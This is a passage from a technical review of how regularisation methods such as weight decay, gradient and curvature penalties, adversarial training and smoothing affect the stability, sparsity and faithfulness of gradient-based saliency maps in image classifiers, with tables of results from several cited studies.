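On MNIST, people chose the new digit as the most plausible label for 16.4 per cent of the images made with the penalised network, compared with 2.0 per cent for the ordinary one. On SVHN, they did so for 46.3 and 40.0 per cent. The penalised networks' mistakes also counted as "reasonable" more often (41.8 per cent compared with 26.0 on MNIST, and 81.5 compared with 63.3 on SVHN). But these differences were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.08), and a mistake also counted as reasonable if the person found the image unrecognisable.

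If the aim is only a smaller slope, an ordinary L2 penalty may work nearly as well as penalising the Jacobian directly. In Hoffman and colleagues' experiment on MNIST, the L2 penalty achieved 89 per cent of the direct penalty's reduction in the Jacobian norm, though some of that reduction may come from rescaling.

### Penalising curvature

Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, penalised the largest eigenvalue $\xi_{\max}$ of the Hessian of the loss:

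$$L(x, y) + \beta s\,\xi_{\max}$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $s$ scales it to a size similar to the loss. Curvature limits how fast the gradient can change, so a small eigenvalue should keep the map stable.

The logits of a ReLU network have no curvature inside a linear piece, but the loss does, because softmax is curved. If $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits, $p$ the vector of predicted probabilities and $y$ the correct label written as a vector of zeros and a one, the gradient of the loss is $J^\top(p - y)$. Inside a linear piece, only $p$ changes with the input, so the Hessian is

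$$H = J^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\right)J$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, this matrix has 3,072 rows and columns, but its non-zero eigenvalues are the same as those of a 10 × 10 matrix, so the penalty is practical to compute.

With two classes, the largest eigenvalue works out as

$$\xi_{\max} = \pi(1-\pi)\,\|\nabla_x(f_1 - f_2)\|^2$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the logits. So for a ReLU network this "curvature" penalty is really a penalty on slope. Like the dropout penalty, it fades when the network is confident, and it doesn't count the kinks between linear pieces.

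Wang and colleagues used a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 to compare the penalty with adversarial training and with IG-NORM, which penalises how much an attack can change the network's integrated gradients. They then altered test images to change the map without changing the predicted class. They used one attack to try to displace the 20 highest-scoring features and another to push the map towards a chosen target.

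| Training | Hours per pass through the data | Training accuracy (%) | Top 20 kept, displacement attack (%) | Top 20 kept, targeted attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | not given | not given | 17 | 16 |
| Curvature penalty | 0.18 | 81.2 | 23 | 27 |
| Adversarial training | 0.24 | 82.9 | 14 | 35 |
| IG-NORM | 0.44 | 49.5 | 52 | 85 |

(The maps are gradient times input. The last two columns are averages over attacks that changed each pixel by up to 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels of brightness out of 255.)

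The curvature penalty helped, but most of the top features still changed. IG-NORM gave far more stable maps, but its network classified only half its training images correctly, so the maps may be stable partly because the network learned very little. The curvature penalty also lowers accuracy if it is too strong. Raising $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.9 cut training accuracy from 81 to 62 per cent.

The comparison is unfair to adversarial training because the images were changed so little during training. The total change to an image had a norm of at most 0.25 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, which is smaller than changing one pixel by one level of brightness. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling the pixels to between 0 and 1, which makes the same limit much looser, gave far better results. They also tested a 50-layer residual network that others had trained adversarially on ImageNet with larger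 changes. Under the displacement attack, this network kept about 74 per cent of its top 1,000 features, while an ordinary network kept 24 per cent.

### Adversarial training and its price

Adversarial training replaces the loss at each training input with the highest loss nearby:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta,\, y;\, \theta)\right]$$

where no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so the training program takes a series of small steps that raise the loss. Each step needs another pass forwards and backwards through the network. With 40 steps, an update takes about 41 times as much computation as usual. A version with a single step roughly tripled the training time in Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiments.

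By the earlier approximation for a small attack, this highest loss is about

$$L(x, y) + \epsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

so this form of adversarial training is roughly a penalty on the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Such a penalty favours sparse gradients, as in the earlier example with two layers of weights.

Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) made the most extensive measurements of how adversarial training affects maps, in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five ImageNet networks on 2,000 photographs that both versions classified correctly. In the pointing game, a map succeeds if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside the box that people drew around the object. In the stricter overlap test, a box derived from the map must overlap sufficiently with the human one.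 The table gives percentages for ordinary training, then adversarial training.

| Network | Accuracy | Pointing game, gradient map | Overlap test, gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6 → 39.8 | 76.5 → 79.9 | 43.0 → 46.3 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.8 → 50.9 | 76.4 → 85.8 | 48.3 → 52.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2 → 56.3 | 64.5 → 86.2 | 36.5 → 54.1 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 → 66.1 | 66.2 → 86.0 | 36.0 → 56.1 |
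| MobileNet-v2 | 71.9 → 50.4 | 79.1 → 83.3 | 47.3 → 50.6 |

The gradient maps improved in every network, but accuracy fell by 11 to 21 percentage points. The two most accurate ordinary networks had the worst maps, and their maps improved the most.

Networks can gain much of the improvement without the loss of accuracy. Nourelahi and colleagues also tested AdvProp, which trains a network on both original and altered images. An AdvProp version of ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 77.3 per cent, slightly above the ordinary network's, and scored 75.6 per cent in the pointing game and 48.9 per cent in the overlap test. Its gain was about half that of full adversarial training in the pointing game and 70 per cent of it in the overlap test. Han and colleagues' dual networks for medical images were also trained on both kinds of image and kept most of their accuracy.

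Someone who only wants to locate the object may not need to retrain the network. Grad-CAM makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, weighting each channel by its average gradient. On the ordinary ResNet-50, it scored 92.0 per cent in the pointing game, higher than the gradient map of the adversarially trained network. Adversarial training did not improve Grad-CAM's score.

These scores assume that a network should rely on what is inside the box. Nourelahi and colleagues also used tests that avoid this assumption by deleting or inserting the highest-scoring pixels, but the deletion test favoured the adversarially trained networks while the insertion test favoured the ordinary ones. Differences in confidence probably explain this disagreement. Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's average confidence from 0.89 to 0.56, and a network's average deletion score had a rank correlation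 of 0.88 with its average confidence. Neither test can fairly compare the maps of networks that differ so much in confidence.

The benefit may not carry over to every kind of data either. Adversarial training improved McClure and colleagues' maps of brain activity but worsened Majdandzic and colleagues' maps of artificial DNA.

### The role of weight decay in sparse maps

In the proof from *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, weight decay controls the Barron norm, and the gradient penalty controls the total variation, which is the average sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

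Weight decay alone does not favour sparse gradients. In a two-layer network, a hidden unit with incoming weights $w$ and outgoing weight $a$ adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}(a^2 + \|w\|^2)$ to the penalty. As in the earlier two-layer example, the smallest penalty for a given contribution to the function is $\lambda|a|\,\|w\|$. This depends on the length of $w$ but not its direction, so a unit that responds to one pixel with $w = (1, 0)$ has the same penalty as one that responds to two with $w = (0.71, 0.71)$. The total-variation penalty is lower for the single-pixel unit, because the absolute values of its weights sum to 1 rather than 1.41.

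Total variation does not limit how steep a function can be. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a function rises from 0 to 1 over an interval of width $h$. Its slope is $1/h$ on a fraction $h$ of the inputs, so its total variation is 1 whatever the width. With a finite training set, the network could even fit the whole rise between two training examples, where the penalty is not computed. Weight decay does limit steepness, because two ReLU units can produce the rise only with a total weight of about $2/h$, which is 20 for a width of 0.1 and 200 for a width of 0.01.

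In this theory, the gradient penalty makes the map sparse and weight decay keeps the function from changing too abruptly. The proof covers only two-layer networks, which are much shallower than the image networks in this section. It also concerns sparsity rather than stability, and a sparse map can still highlight different pixels after a small change in the image.

### Smoothing the network's internal maps

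*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* reports such a conflict between sparsity and stability, and tries to resolve it by blurring values inside the network. A convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, each of which records where in the image a certain pattern occurs. If $A$ is this stack, the added block computes

$$A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}(G_\sigma(A))$$

where $G_\sigma$ blurs each feature map with a fixed Gaussian filter and the 1 × 1 convolution learns how to mix the blurred maps. The original $A$ also passes through, so fine detail can still reach later layers. Unlike SmoothGrad, the block is part of the network and changes its predictions.

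The study used a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST and residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Each entry below gives the results for ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with the smoothing block, in that order.

| Data | Accuracy (%) | Sparsity of the gradient map | Instability relative to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9 → 79.9 → 80.3 | 0.54 → 0.74 → 0.73 | 11.03 → 13.12 → 11.77 |
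| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 → 80.5 → 80.8 | 0.49 → 0.68 → 0.67 | 2.33 → 2.55 → 2.54 |
| Imagenette | 96.3 → 70.8 → 66.6 | 0.51 → 0.53 → 0.54 | 2.74 → 2.88 → 2.77 |

(Sparsity is the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have equal scores and close to 1 if a few pixels have nearly all of the total.)

Adversarial training made the maps much sparser on two datasets. On Imagenette, it lowered accuracy by 25 points but barely made the maps sparser. Adding random noise to the images changed the maps from adversarially trained networks less than those from ordinary ones, and smoothing reduced the change further.

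The apparent loss of stability under adversarial training in the last column may be partly a product of the measure, which divides the change in the map by the change in the logits. Adversarial training is meant to keep the output steady, so this ratio can rise even if the map becomes more stable. For example, if noise changes an ordinary network's map by 20 per cent and its logits by 0.5, the ratio is 0.4. If it changes an adversarially trained network's map by only 10 per cent but its logits by 0.2, the ratio is 0.5.

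Smoothing reversed most of the rise in this ratio on Fashion-MNIST and Imagenette, but almost none of it on CIFAR-10. Mean and median filters worked about as well as the Gaussian one, though the best filter varied between datasets. The comparison didn't include a network with smoothing and ordinary training, so it doesn't show whether smoothing could give some of the benefit without the drawbacks of adversarial training.

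People also rated the smoothed maps higher. In the study, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated maps from 1 to 5 on whether they gave enough information to understand the decision. The average was 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 for adversarial training plus smoothing. For trust in the classification, the scores were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. Adversarial training accounted for most of the improvement in understanding and nearly all of the improvement in trust.

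### Weight decay against dedicated penalties

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022) made a direct comparison that includes weight decay in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*. They measured what share of a map's highest-scoring features stayed at the top when an attack tried to displace them.

Their own method, R2ET, starts from the observation that two features swap places only if the change in their scores exceeds the gap between them. Lower curvature reduces the change but doesn't widen the gap. R2ET therefore does both:

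$$L \;-\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i \le k < j} (I_i - I_j) \;+\; \lambda_2 \|H\|$$

where $I_i$ is the score of the $i$th highest feature, $k$ is the number of top features and $H$ is the Hessian of the predicted probability. This also suggests a weakness of weight decay. If decay only rescales the gradient, the gap and the change shrink together and the ranking is no safer.

The table gives the percentage of top features kept on three tabular datasets (Adult, Bank and COMPAS), two image datasets, and two sets of brain networks (ADHD and BP).

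| Training | Adult | Bank | COMPAS | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ADHD | BP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 87.6 | 83.0 | 84.2 | 59.0 | 66.5 | 45.5 | 69.4 |
| Weight decay | 91.7 | 82.4 | 87.7 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 47.6 | 69.4 |
| Softplus units | 97.4 | 95.4 | 99.5 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 42.5 | 68.7 |
| Hessian penalty (estimated norm) | 87.1 | 78.4 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 75.0 |
| Wang and colleagues' curvature penalty | 91.2 | 76.3 | 82.1 | – | – | – | – |
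| One-step adversarial training | 68.4 | 80.0 | 84.2 | 56.0 | 61.6 | 59.4 | 72.0 |
| R2ET | 92.1 | 80.4 | 92.0 | 85.7 | 75.0 | 71.6 | 71.5 |

On all three tabular datasets, weight decay did better than either curvature penalty. Replacing the activation function with softplus did better still, and it needed no extra term in the loss. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, weight decay gave no benefit, while the Hessian penalty raised the share by 26 and 11 points respectively.

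Chen and colleagues tried five strengths of weight decay and chose the one that gave the most stable maps while keeping performance close to the ordinary model's, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain why decay failed on images. The networks they used might explain it. For CIFAR-10, they started from a trained ResNet18 and continued training for at most ten passes through the data, which gave the decay little time to act. ResNet18 also has batch normalisation, which cancels the direct effect of decay on most layers.

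The MNIST network computed two vectors from a pair of images and used the angle between them to predict whether the images showed the same digit. Shrinking both vectors leaves the angle unchanged, so weight decay in the layer that produces them has no direct effect either. Weight decay nearly doubled the correlation between maps under heavy noise in Dombrowski and colleagues' network, which had neither batch normalisation nor an angle-based output.

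Measured stability also depends on the type of disturbance, because an attack searches for the weakest point, which random noise rarely hits. Results can also differ widely between attacks. On the ADHD data, the unregularised network kept 81.1 per cent of its top features when the attack maximised the overall distance between the maps, but only 45.5 per cent when it targeted the feature ranking.

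The low scores for adversarial training are weak evidence about the standard method, because Chen and colleagues used a fast, one-step version that they describe as unstable, and they aimed it at the ranking of features instead of the loss.

### Which gains need a dedicated method?

Weight decay can make maps more stable under random noise with almost no extra computation. In Dombrowski and colleagues' networks, strong decay worked about as well as a small Hessian penalty. If a network has no batch normalisation, it makes sense to try weight decay first, and to use more of it than would be best for accuracy alone. For small networks on tabular data, changing the activation function to softplus looks even better.

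Image maps that must withstand deliberate attacks need a dedicated penalty, and so do sparse maps. Batch normalisation and dropout don't seem to be substitutes for one, since Ross and Doshi-Velez's networks had both and their gradients still became visibly smoother with a penalty. Training on both original and altered images is preferable to training on altered images alone when accuracy matters.

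Weight decay still has an advantage over most of these methods because it discourages the network from adding the same function to every logit. Ross and Doshi-Velez's penalty, Wang and colleagues' penalty and adversarial training depend only on the loss, which such an addition leaves unchanged, so they don't prevent it. Anyone who draws maps from logits should therefore keep some weight decay when adding a dedicated penalty, or draw the maps from the loss instead.

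It is still uncertain how much methods that target smoothness directly add to well-tuned weight decay in image networks. None of these studies compared strong weight decay with full adversarial training in networks without batch normalisation, where weight decay is most likely to work.

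## Can a smoother gradient map be a less truthful one?

We can get a smoother gradient map by smoothing the map after training, as SmoothGrad does, or by training a smoother network and using its gradient unchanged. Smoothing the map can hide what the network does. Training a smoother network gives a map that is true of that network, but we may learn little from it about the network we would have trained otherwise.

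The earlier function $x + 0.01\sin(500x)$, whose slope swings between −4 and 6, shows the difference. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, SmoothGrad's average slope is

$$1 + 5\,e^{-(500\sigma)^2/2}\cos(500x)$$

With $\sigma = 0.01$, the wave adds less than 0.00002 to the smoothed slope, so SmoothGrad gives a slope of about 1 everywhere. That matches the overall trend, but at some inputs, raising $x$ by 0.001 lowers the output by nearly 0.004. If a regulariser makes the network learn $x$ instead, the raw slope is 1 everywhere. Anyone still using the old network would learn nothing about its wave from the new network's map.

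SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a blurred function, which averages the original function's outputs over noisy copies of each input. Blurring can add effects as well as remove them. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.9)$ is flat at $x = 0.8$, so small changes to $x$ there don't affect the output. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2, about 31 per cent of the noisy copies exceed 0.9, where the slope is 1, so SmoothGrad gives a slope of 0.31 at $x = 0.8$.

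### More agreement, less fidelity

In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2025) prove two upper limits for SmoothGrad that depend on the noise level $\sigma$. The first limits how much the map depends on any single training example. They call this stability, meaning stability to changes in the training data, not the input. This limit falls in proportion to $\sigma^{-1/(1+\beta c)}$, where $\beta$ measures how fast the gradient of the loss changes with the weights and $c$ sets the learning rate. The second limits the distance between the SmoothGrad map and the raw gradient map, and it grows in proportion to $\sigma\sqrt{m}$ for an input with $m$ features. If $\beta c = 1$, quadrupling the noise halves the first limit and quadruples the second.

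The second limit fits the earlier argument about curvature. The noise moves the input by about $\sigma\sqrt{m}$, and the gradient can change by at most that distance times the largest Hessian norm. SmoothGrad should therefore distort the map less in a network with low curvature.

To measure agreement, Ye and Farnia trained two 50-layer residual networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared the 500 highest-scoring pixels in the two networks' maps of the same image and divided the number of shared pixels by the number that appeared in either map's top 500. SmoothGrad raised this overlap from 0.061 to 0.122, so the networks shared roughly 109 of their top 500 pixels instead of 57, but almost four fifths still differed.

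Ye and Farnia suggest that debugging a misclassification requires a map close to the raw gradient, while learning about the world requires one that does not depend on a particular training set. This seems sensible, but their "fidelity" measures only closeness to the raw gradient, so the raw gradient scores perfectly by definition. Fidelity can therefore differ from faithfulness. For example, if a network adds the same function to every logit, a map that removes that function's effect has lower fidelity but describes the predictions better.

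### Averaging over noisy weights

Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, add noise to the network's weights instead of the image. They multiply every weight by a random number with mean 1, compute the gradient map, and average the maps from many such networks. They recommend enough noise to remove about 5 per cent of the network's accuracy above chance, so a network with 90 per cent accuracy on ten equally common classes would fall to about 86 per cent. FusionGrad combines NoiseGrad with SmoothGrad, using half as much of each kind of noise.

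Bykov and colleagues tested the methods on handwritten digits pasted onto random photographs. The backgrounds carried no information about the label, so a good map should highlight the digit.

| Method | Localisation | Faithfulness | Instability | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.73 | 0.341 | 0.076 | 0.63 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.83 | 0.347 | 0.059 | 0.53 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.83 | 0.364 | 0.022 | 0.58 |
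| FusionGrad | 0.84 | 0.370 | 0.015 | 0.57 |

(Localisation measures how well the top pixels match the digit. Faithfulness is a correlation between the scores of removed pixels and the change in the network's output. Lower instability is better.)

FusionGrad cut instability by 80 per cent but raised faithfulness by only 0.03, and the faithfulness scores varied far more than that from image to image. The gain in stability is therefore a poor measure of how much more the map reveals about the network. Localisation also improved, which is more encouraging because it shows that averaging can bring a map closer to the features that determine the label.

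Bykov and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad's usual noise level is high enough to lower accuracy significantly. They suspect that SmoothGrad works partly by moving some copies of the image across the boundary between classes, where the gradient is steepest. If so, part of the map describes how the network treats images that it labels differently from the original.

### Planted variants in real genomes

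The height data in Reynolds and Pan's test came from the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data on about 500,000 people. A person can have zero, one or two copies of a variant. The 400 planted variants were of four kinds, with 100 of each:

- **Additive:** each copy has the same effect.
- **Dominant:** one copy has the full effect.
- **Recessive:** only two copies have an effect.
- **Interacting:** the effect depends on a second variant, and neither has much effect alone.

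Recall is the share of planted variants that an attribution method ranks in the top 1 per cent of all variants. Precision is estimated from the decoys, which are real variants shuffled between people. Real variants with no effect should reach the top 1 per cent about as often as decoys do, so if that group contains 100 real variants and 20 decoys, the estimated precision is 80 per cent. The table shows the results without and with SmoothGrad.

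| Measure | Raw gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, additive (%) | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Recall, dominant (%) | 99 → 99 | 39 → 99 |
| Recall, recessive (%) | 15 → 16 | 1 → 24 |
| Recall, interacting (%) | 20 → 20 | 20 → 21 |
| Precision (%) | 92 → 92 | 77 → 85 |
| Variation between networks | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.46 → 0.43 |

(Variation is the median, over all variants, of the standard deviation of a variant's score divided by its mean, across ten networks.)

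SmoothGrad raised recall by 0.16 and precision by 0.06 on average across four attribution methods. Almost all of the improvement came from integrated gradients and two similar methods. SmoothGrad barely changed the raw gradient's recall and precision, and made its scores slightly less consistent between networks. The raw gradient without smoothing had the best overall score.

SmoothGrad may have improved integrated gradients mainly by making them behave more like the raw gradient, rather than by removing noise from the gradient. The integrated gradients method multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the input and a baseline, for which Reynolds and Pan used the most common genotype. Only 10 to 14 per cent of people carried a given dominant variant, so for everyone else the difference, and therefore the score, was zero. Adding noise to the input makes the difference non-zero,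 so the gradient affects the score again.

Reynolds and Pan also averaged the size of each variant's score over about 33,000 people before ranking the variants, which would have evened out much of the variation. SmoothGrad might improve the raw gradient more in a map for one person or one photograph. We also cannot tell from the study whether the networks' batch normalisation, dropout and weight decay made smoothing unnecessary.

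### Smoothing the network instead

Mehrpanah and colleagues compare smoothing the map with smoothing the network, using the expected frequency of the map:

$$\mathrm{EF} = \sum_\omega \omega\, S(\omega)$$

Here $S(\omega)$ is the share of the map's power at spatial frequency $\omega$. If 80 per cent of the power is at frequency 1 and 20 per cent at frequency 10, the expected frequency is 2.8. The explanation gap of a method such as SmoothGrad is the squared distance between its map and the raw gradient map, summed over the inputs. In practice, the gap is estimated by the difference in expected frequency.

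On Imagenette, a strongly rounded softplus reduced graininess more than SmoothGrad did. The softplus network's raw gradient has no explanation gap by definition, while SmoothGrad had an estimated gap of 0.104 in the ReLU network. As the curvature argument suggests, SmoothGrad had little left to change in the smoother softplus network, where it changed the expected frequency by only about 0.005.

The estimated gap is a weak test of truthfulness, however, because expected frequency doesn't depend on where the highlights are. A map and its mirror image have the same expected frequency, so a method that highlighted the wrong side of every photograph could have an estimated gap of zero. Integrated gradients had a gap of only 0.007 in the ReLU network, even though it measures contribution rather than sensitivity.

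A smoother network can also be less accurate. In the main experiments, training on Imagenette stopped once validation accuracy reached 60 per cent. When Mehrpanah and colleagues removed this cap and trained for about 200 passes through the data, networks with more rounded units reached lower accuracy. Some of the fine detail that the ReLU network responds to evidently helps it classify images, so we should not dismiss all the grain in its map as noise.

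Their theory links how sharply the output changes as pixel values change to how grainy the map looks, two kinds of frequency that otherwise need separate evidence. Roughly, neighbouring pixels in a photograph have similar values, so a network that reacts sharply to small differences in value tends to have very different derivatives at neighbouring pixels. If this is right, weight decay should make maps less grainy, because it makes functions vary more slowly. However, the proof treats the network as a simpler kind of model, and the experiments did not vary weight decay. A vision transformer with ReLUs also had a slightly lower expected frequency (0.239) than one with rounded units (0.248), the opposite of what the theory predicts.

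Batch normalisation made the maps much grainier in these experiments, whether the units were sharp or rounded. This agrees with the evidence from photographs that batch normalisation makes networks more sensitive to noise, but contrasts with its apparent benefit in some networks for artificial DNA. Adding random noise to the training images barely affected graininess.

### Checks with random weights and random labels

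In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two checks to detect maps that look convincing but have little to do with the trained network. The first is the random-weight test described earlier, which they applied layer by layer from the output back to the input. For the second, they trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. This network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

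The raw gradient and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. When the scores kept their signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers became random. The correlation stayed high when they used absolute values, as many published maps do, and people could still make out the photographed bird in the map.

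The network's structure explains part of this. A simple network might apply one 3 × 3 filter to an image, pass the results through ReLU units and add them up. The derivative at a pixel is then the sum of the filter weights for whichever of the nine nearby units are active. In an evenly lit area, the nine units are all active or all inactive, so every pixel has the same derivative. At an edge, only some are active, so the derivative changes. The map therefore traces edges even if the weights are random.

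A method can pass these checks and still mislead. SmoothGrad, for example, can hide real detail, even though its maps changed substantially when the labels were random. The checks also test the attribution method, not the network, so they cannot show whether a regulariser has made the raw gradient more informative.

### Do large gradients mark the useful pixels?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether the pixels with the largest gradients carry more information about the label than those with the smallest. Their measure, DiffROAR, builds on an earlier test called remove and retrain (ROAR) and works as follows:

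1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's logit.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top $k$ per cent of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom $k$ per cent. Set all other pixels to zero.
3. Train a new network on each copy and measure its accuracy on test images treated in the same way.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first:

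$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \mathrm{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k)$$

If the new networks reach 70 and 55 per cent, the score is 15 points. A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful.

Among ordinary networks, the score was positive for a small fully connected network on SVHN, but on Fashion-MNIST it was mostly no better than a random ranking's. It was negative for residual networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet whenever $k$ was below 40 per cent. Adversarially trained networks scored much higher on all four datasets, and stronger attacks during training raised the score further.

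The ordinary networks had an L2 penalty of 0.0005, the strength that gave the best accuracy in Dombrowski and colleagues' experiment. The usual amount of weight decay is therefore not enough to make large gradients mark the useful pixels. Gradients of the loss gave the same results as gradients of the logits, so a term added equally to all the logits cannot explain this failure.

DiffROAR, like any test that retrains, measures a new network, which may use different pixels from the original. The new network can also use the pattern of blank pixels. If an adversarially trained network's map traces an object's outline, that pattern may reveal the object's shape and raise the score.

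### Sensitivity to where the object could have been

To avoid this uncertainty, Shah and colleagues built images with two halves. One half contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the label, and the other contained a meaningless square pattern. The digit was equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. Networks reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed a prediction. Yet the gradient maps of ordinary networks highlighted both halves, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. When the digit was always at the top, the ordinary networks' maps also highlighted only the digit.

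Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, meaning that the map for one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. They analyse a simpler case, shown here with ten inputs. One of the first five inputs is 1 or −1, which gives the label, and the other nine are zero. The sum of the first five always has the right sign, but its gradient is 1 for all five, whichever one holds the signal. They prove that a very wide network with one hidden layer can also have equal gradients for all the inputs that could hold the signal, even when it separates the classes by the largest possible margin for its total weight.

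Weight decay may even encourage leakage. As in the earlier analysis of sparse maps, the weight decay penalty on a hidden unit depends on the length of its weight vector. One unit that responds equally to all five inputs has a weight vector of length √5, or 2.24, while five units that respond to one input each have a total length of 5. The shared unit therefore incurs a smaller penalty, and it spreads the gradient over all five inputs.

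It is debatable whether the leaked gradient is untrue. Raising any of the other four inputs would raise the sum, so the gradient is correct about sensitivity. It is misleading only if we read it as showing which inputs contributed to this prediction. Gradient times input would identify those correctly here, because the other four inputs are zero, but it would not solve the problem in the two-part images, where the meaningless pattern also has bright pixels.

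Adversarial training removes the leakage by changing the function. If an attack can shift every input by 0.35, it can change the sum of five inputs by 1.75, which is enough to reverse the prediction. A robust network could ignore any input whose absolute value is below 0.4. The attack would then reduce the signal from 1 to 0.65, and its changes to the other four inputs would have no effect. This network's gradient is correctly non-zero only at the signal, because small changes to the other inputs don't affect the output. But anyone who used its gradient map to explain the ordinary network would wrongly conclude that the ordinary network ignores those inputs too.

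### Is a map that looks right more likely to be true?

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2023), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that a map makes sense to people to the extent that it lies along the data manifold. At each image, the tangent space is the set of directions in which a small change leaves the image realistic. If $P$ projects a map $E$ onto this space, the measure of alignment is

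$$\frac{\|PE\|}{\|E\|}$$

which is 1 if the map lies entirely along the manifold and 0 if it is perpendicular to it.

In the earlier example of two features that are always equal, the gradients of $x_1$, $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ and $100x_1 - 99x_2$ have alignments of 0.71, 1 and 0.005. Projecting any of these gradients onto the manifold gives (0.5, 0.5). In general, if two functions give the same outputs everywhere on the manifold, their gradients have the same component along it. This component is worth attention because it describes how the output responds to realistic changes.

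The part of the gradient that projection removes can still be true and important. If one of the two sensors behind these features drifts by 0.1, the third function's output changes by about 10 and the second's by 0.05. An engineer needs to know about this difference, and projection would hide it.

To measure alignment, Bordt and colleagues trained a generator that makes 1,024-pixel images of digits from ten numbers, so they could compute the tangent space at every image. A random map would have an alignment of about $\sqrt{10/1024}$, or 0.1. The average alignment was 0.31 for the gradient of an ordinary network, 0.40 for gradient times input and 0.68 for the gradient of an adversarially trained network. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients also raised alignment on all six datasets.

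People preferred the aligned maps. In all 580 comparisons, they said the component along the manifold made more sense than the perpendicular one. In 217 of 253 comparisons on CIFAR-10, they thought gradient times input highlighted the object better than the raw gradient did. Bordt and colleagues take the CIFAR-10 result as a sign that aligned maps also explain more, but maps from gradient times input can look reasonable even when the weights are random. The researchers do not claim that existing gradients are good explanations, and they leave open how alignment relates to randomisation checks and to tests like ROAR.

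A map's appearance is better evidence when the attribution method stays the same and only the network changes. An adversarially trained network's raw gradient looks better than an ordinary network's, and since the method adds nothing to either map, the improvement must come from the network. Adversarially trained networks also score better on DiffROAR. SmoothGrad, by contrast, can make a map look better without any change to the network.

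## Do the same regularisers make hidden units easier to interpret?

Several often-cited results on regularisation and interpretability measure how well a single hidden unit matches a concept that people recognise, such as a dog or a striped texture. They do not measure the clarity of input gradients, which can change independently of this match.

Suppose a layer has a unit $d$ that responds to dogs and a unit $c$ that responds to cars, and the network's output is $2d$. We can replace the two units with mixtures of them:

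$$u_1 = \frac{d + c}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{d - c}{\sqrt 2}$$

If the next layer computes $\sqrt 2\,(u_1 + u_2)$, the output is still $2d$ for every image, so the input gradient is also the same, but neither of the new units responds to dogs alone. Conversely, adding the same function of the input to every logit through a separate path changes the logits' gradients without changing the existing units.

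### How Network Dissection scores a unit

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared units with 1,197 visual concepts, including objects, materials, textures and colours. They used images in which most of these concepts were labelled pixel by pixel. A unit here is one channel of a convolutional layer, which has a value at each position in the image. The method works as follows:

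1. Find the value that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions across all the images.
2. Enlarge the unit's map to the size of the image and mark the region above that value.
3. Divide the area that this region shares with a concept's labelled region by the total area that the two cover, adding up over the images.

A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the result is above 0.04. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its units detect, so two dog detectors count once.

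The threshold is low. If the unit's region and the labelled dogs each cover 100 pixels, an overlap of 8 pixels is enough. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested units that Network Dissection had labelled as object detectors and found that they often missed the object or responded when it was absent. People also judged the automatic labels less accurate than labels written by other people. For the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, they accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of the human ones.

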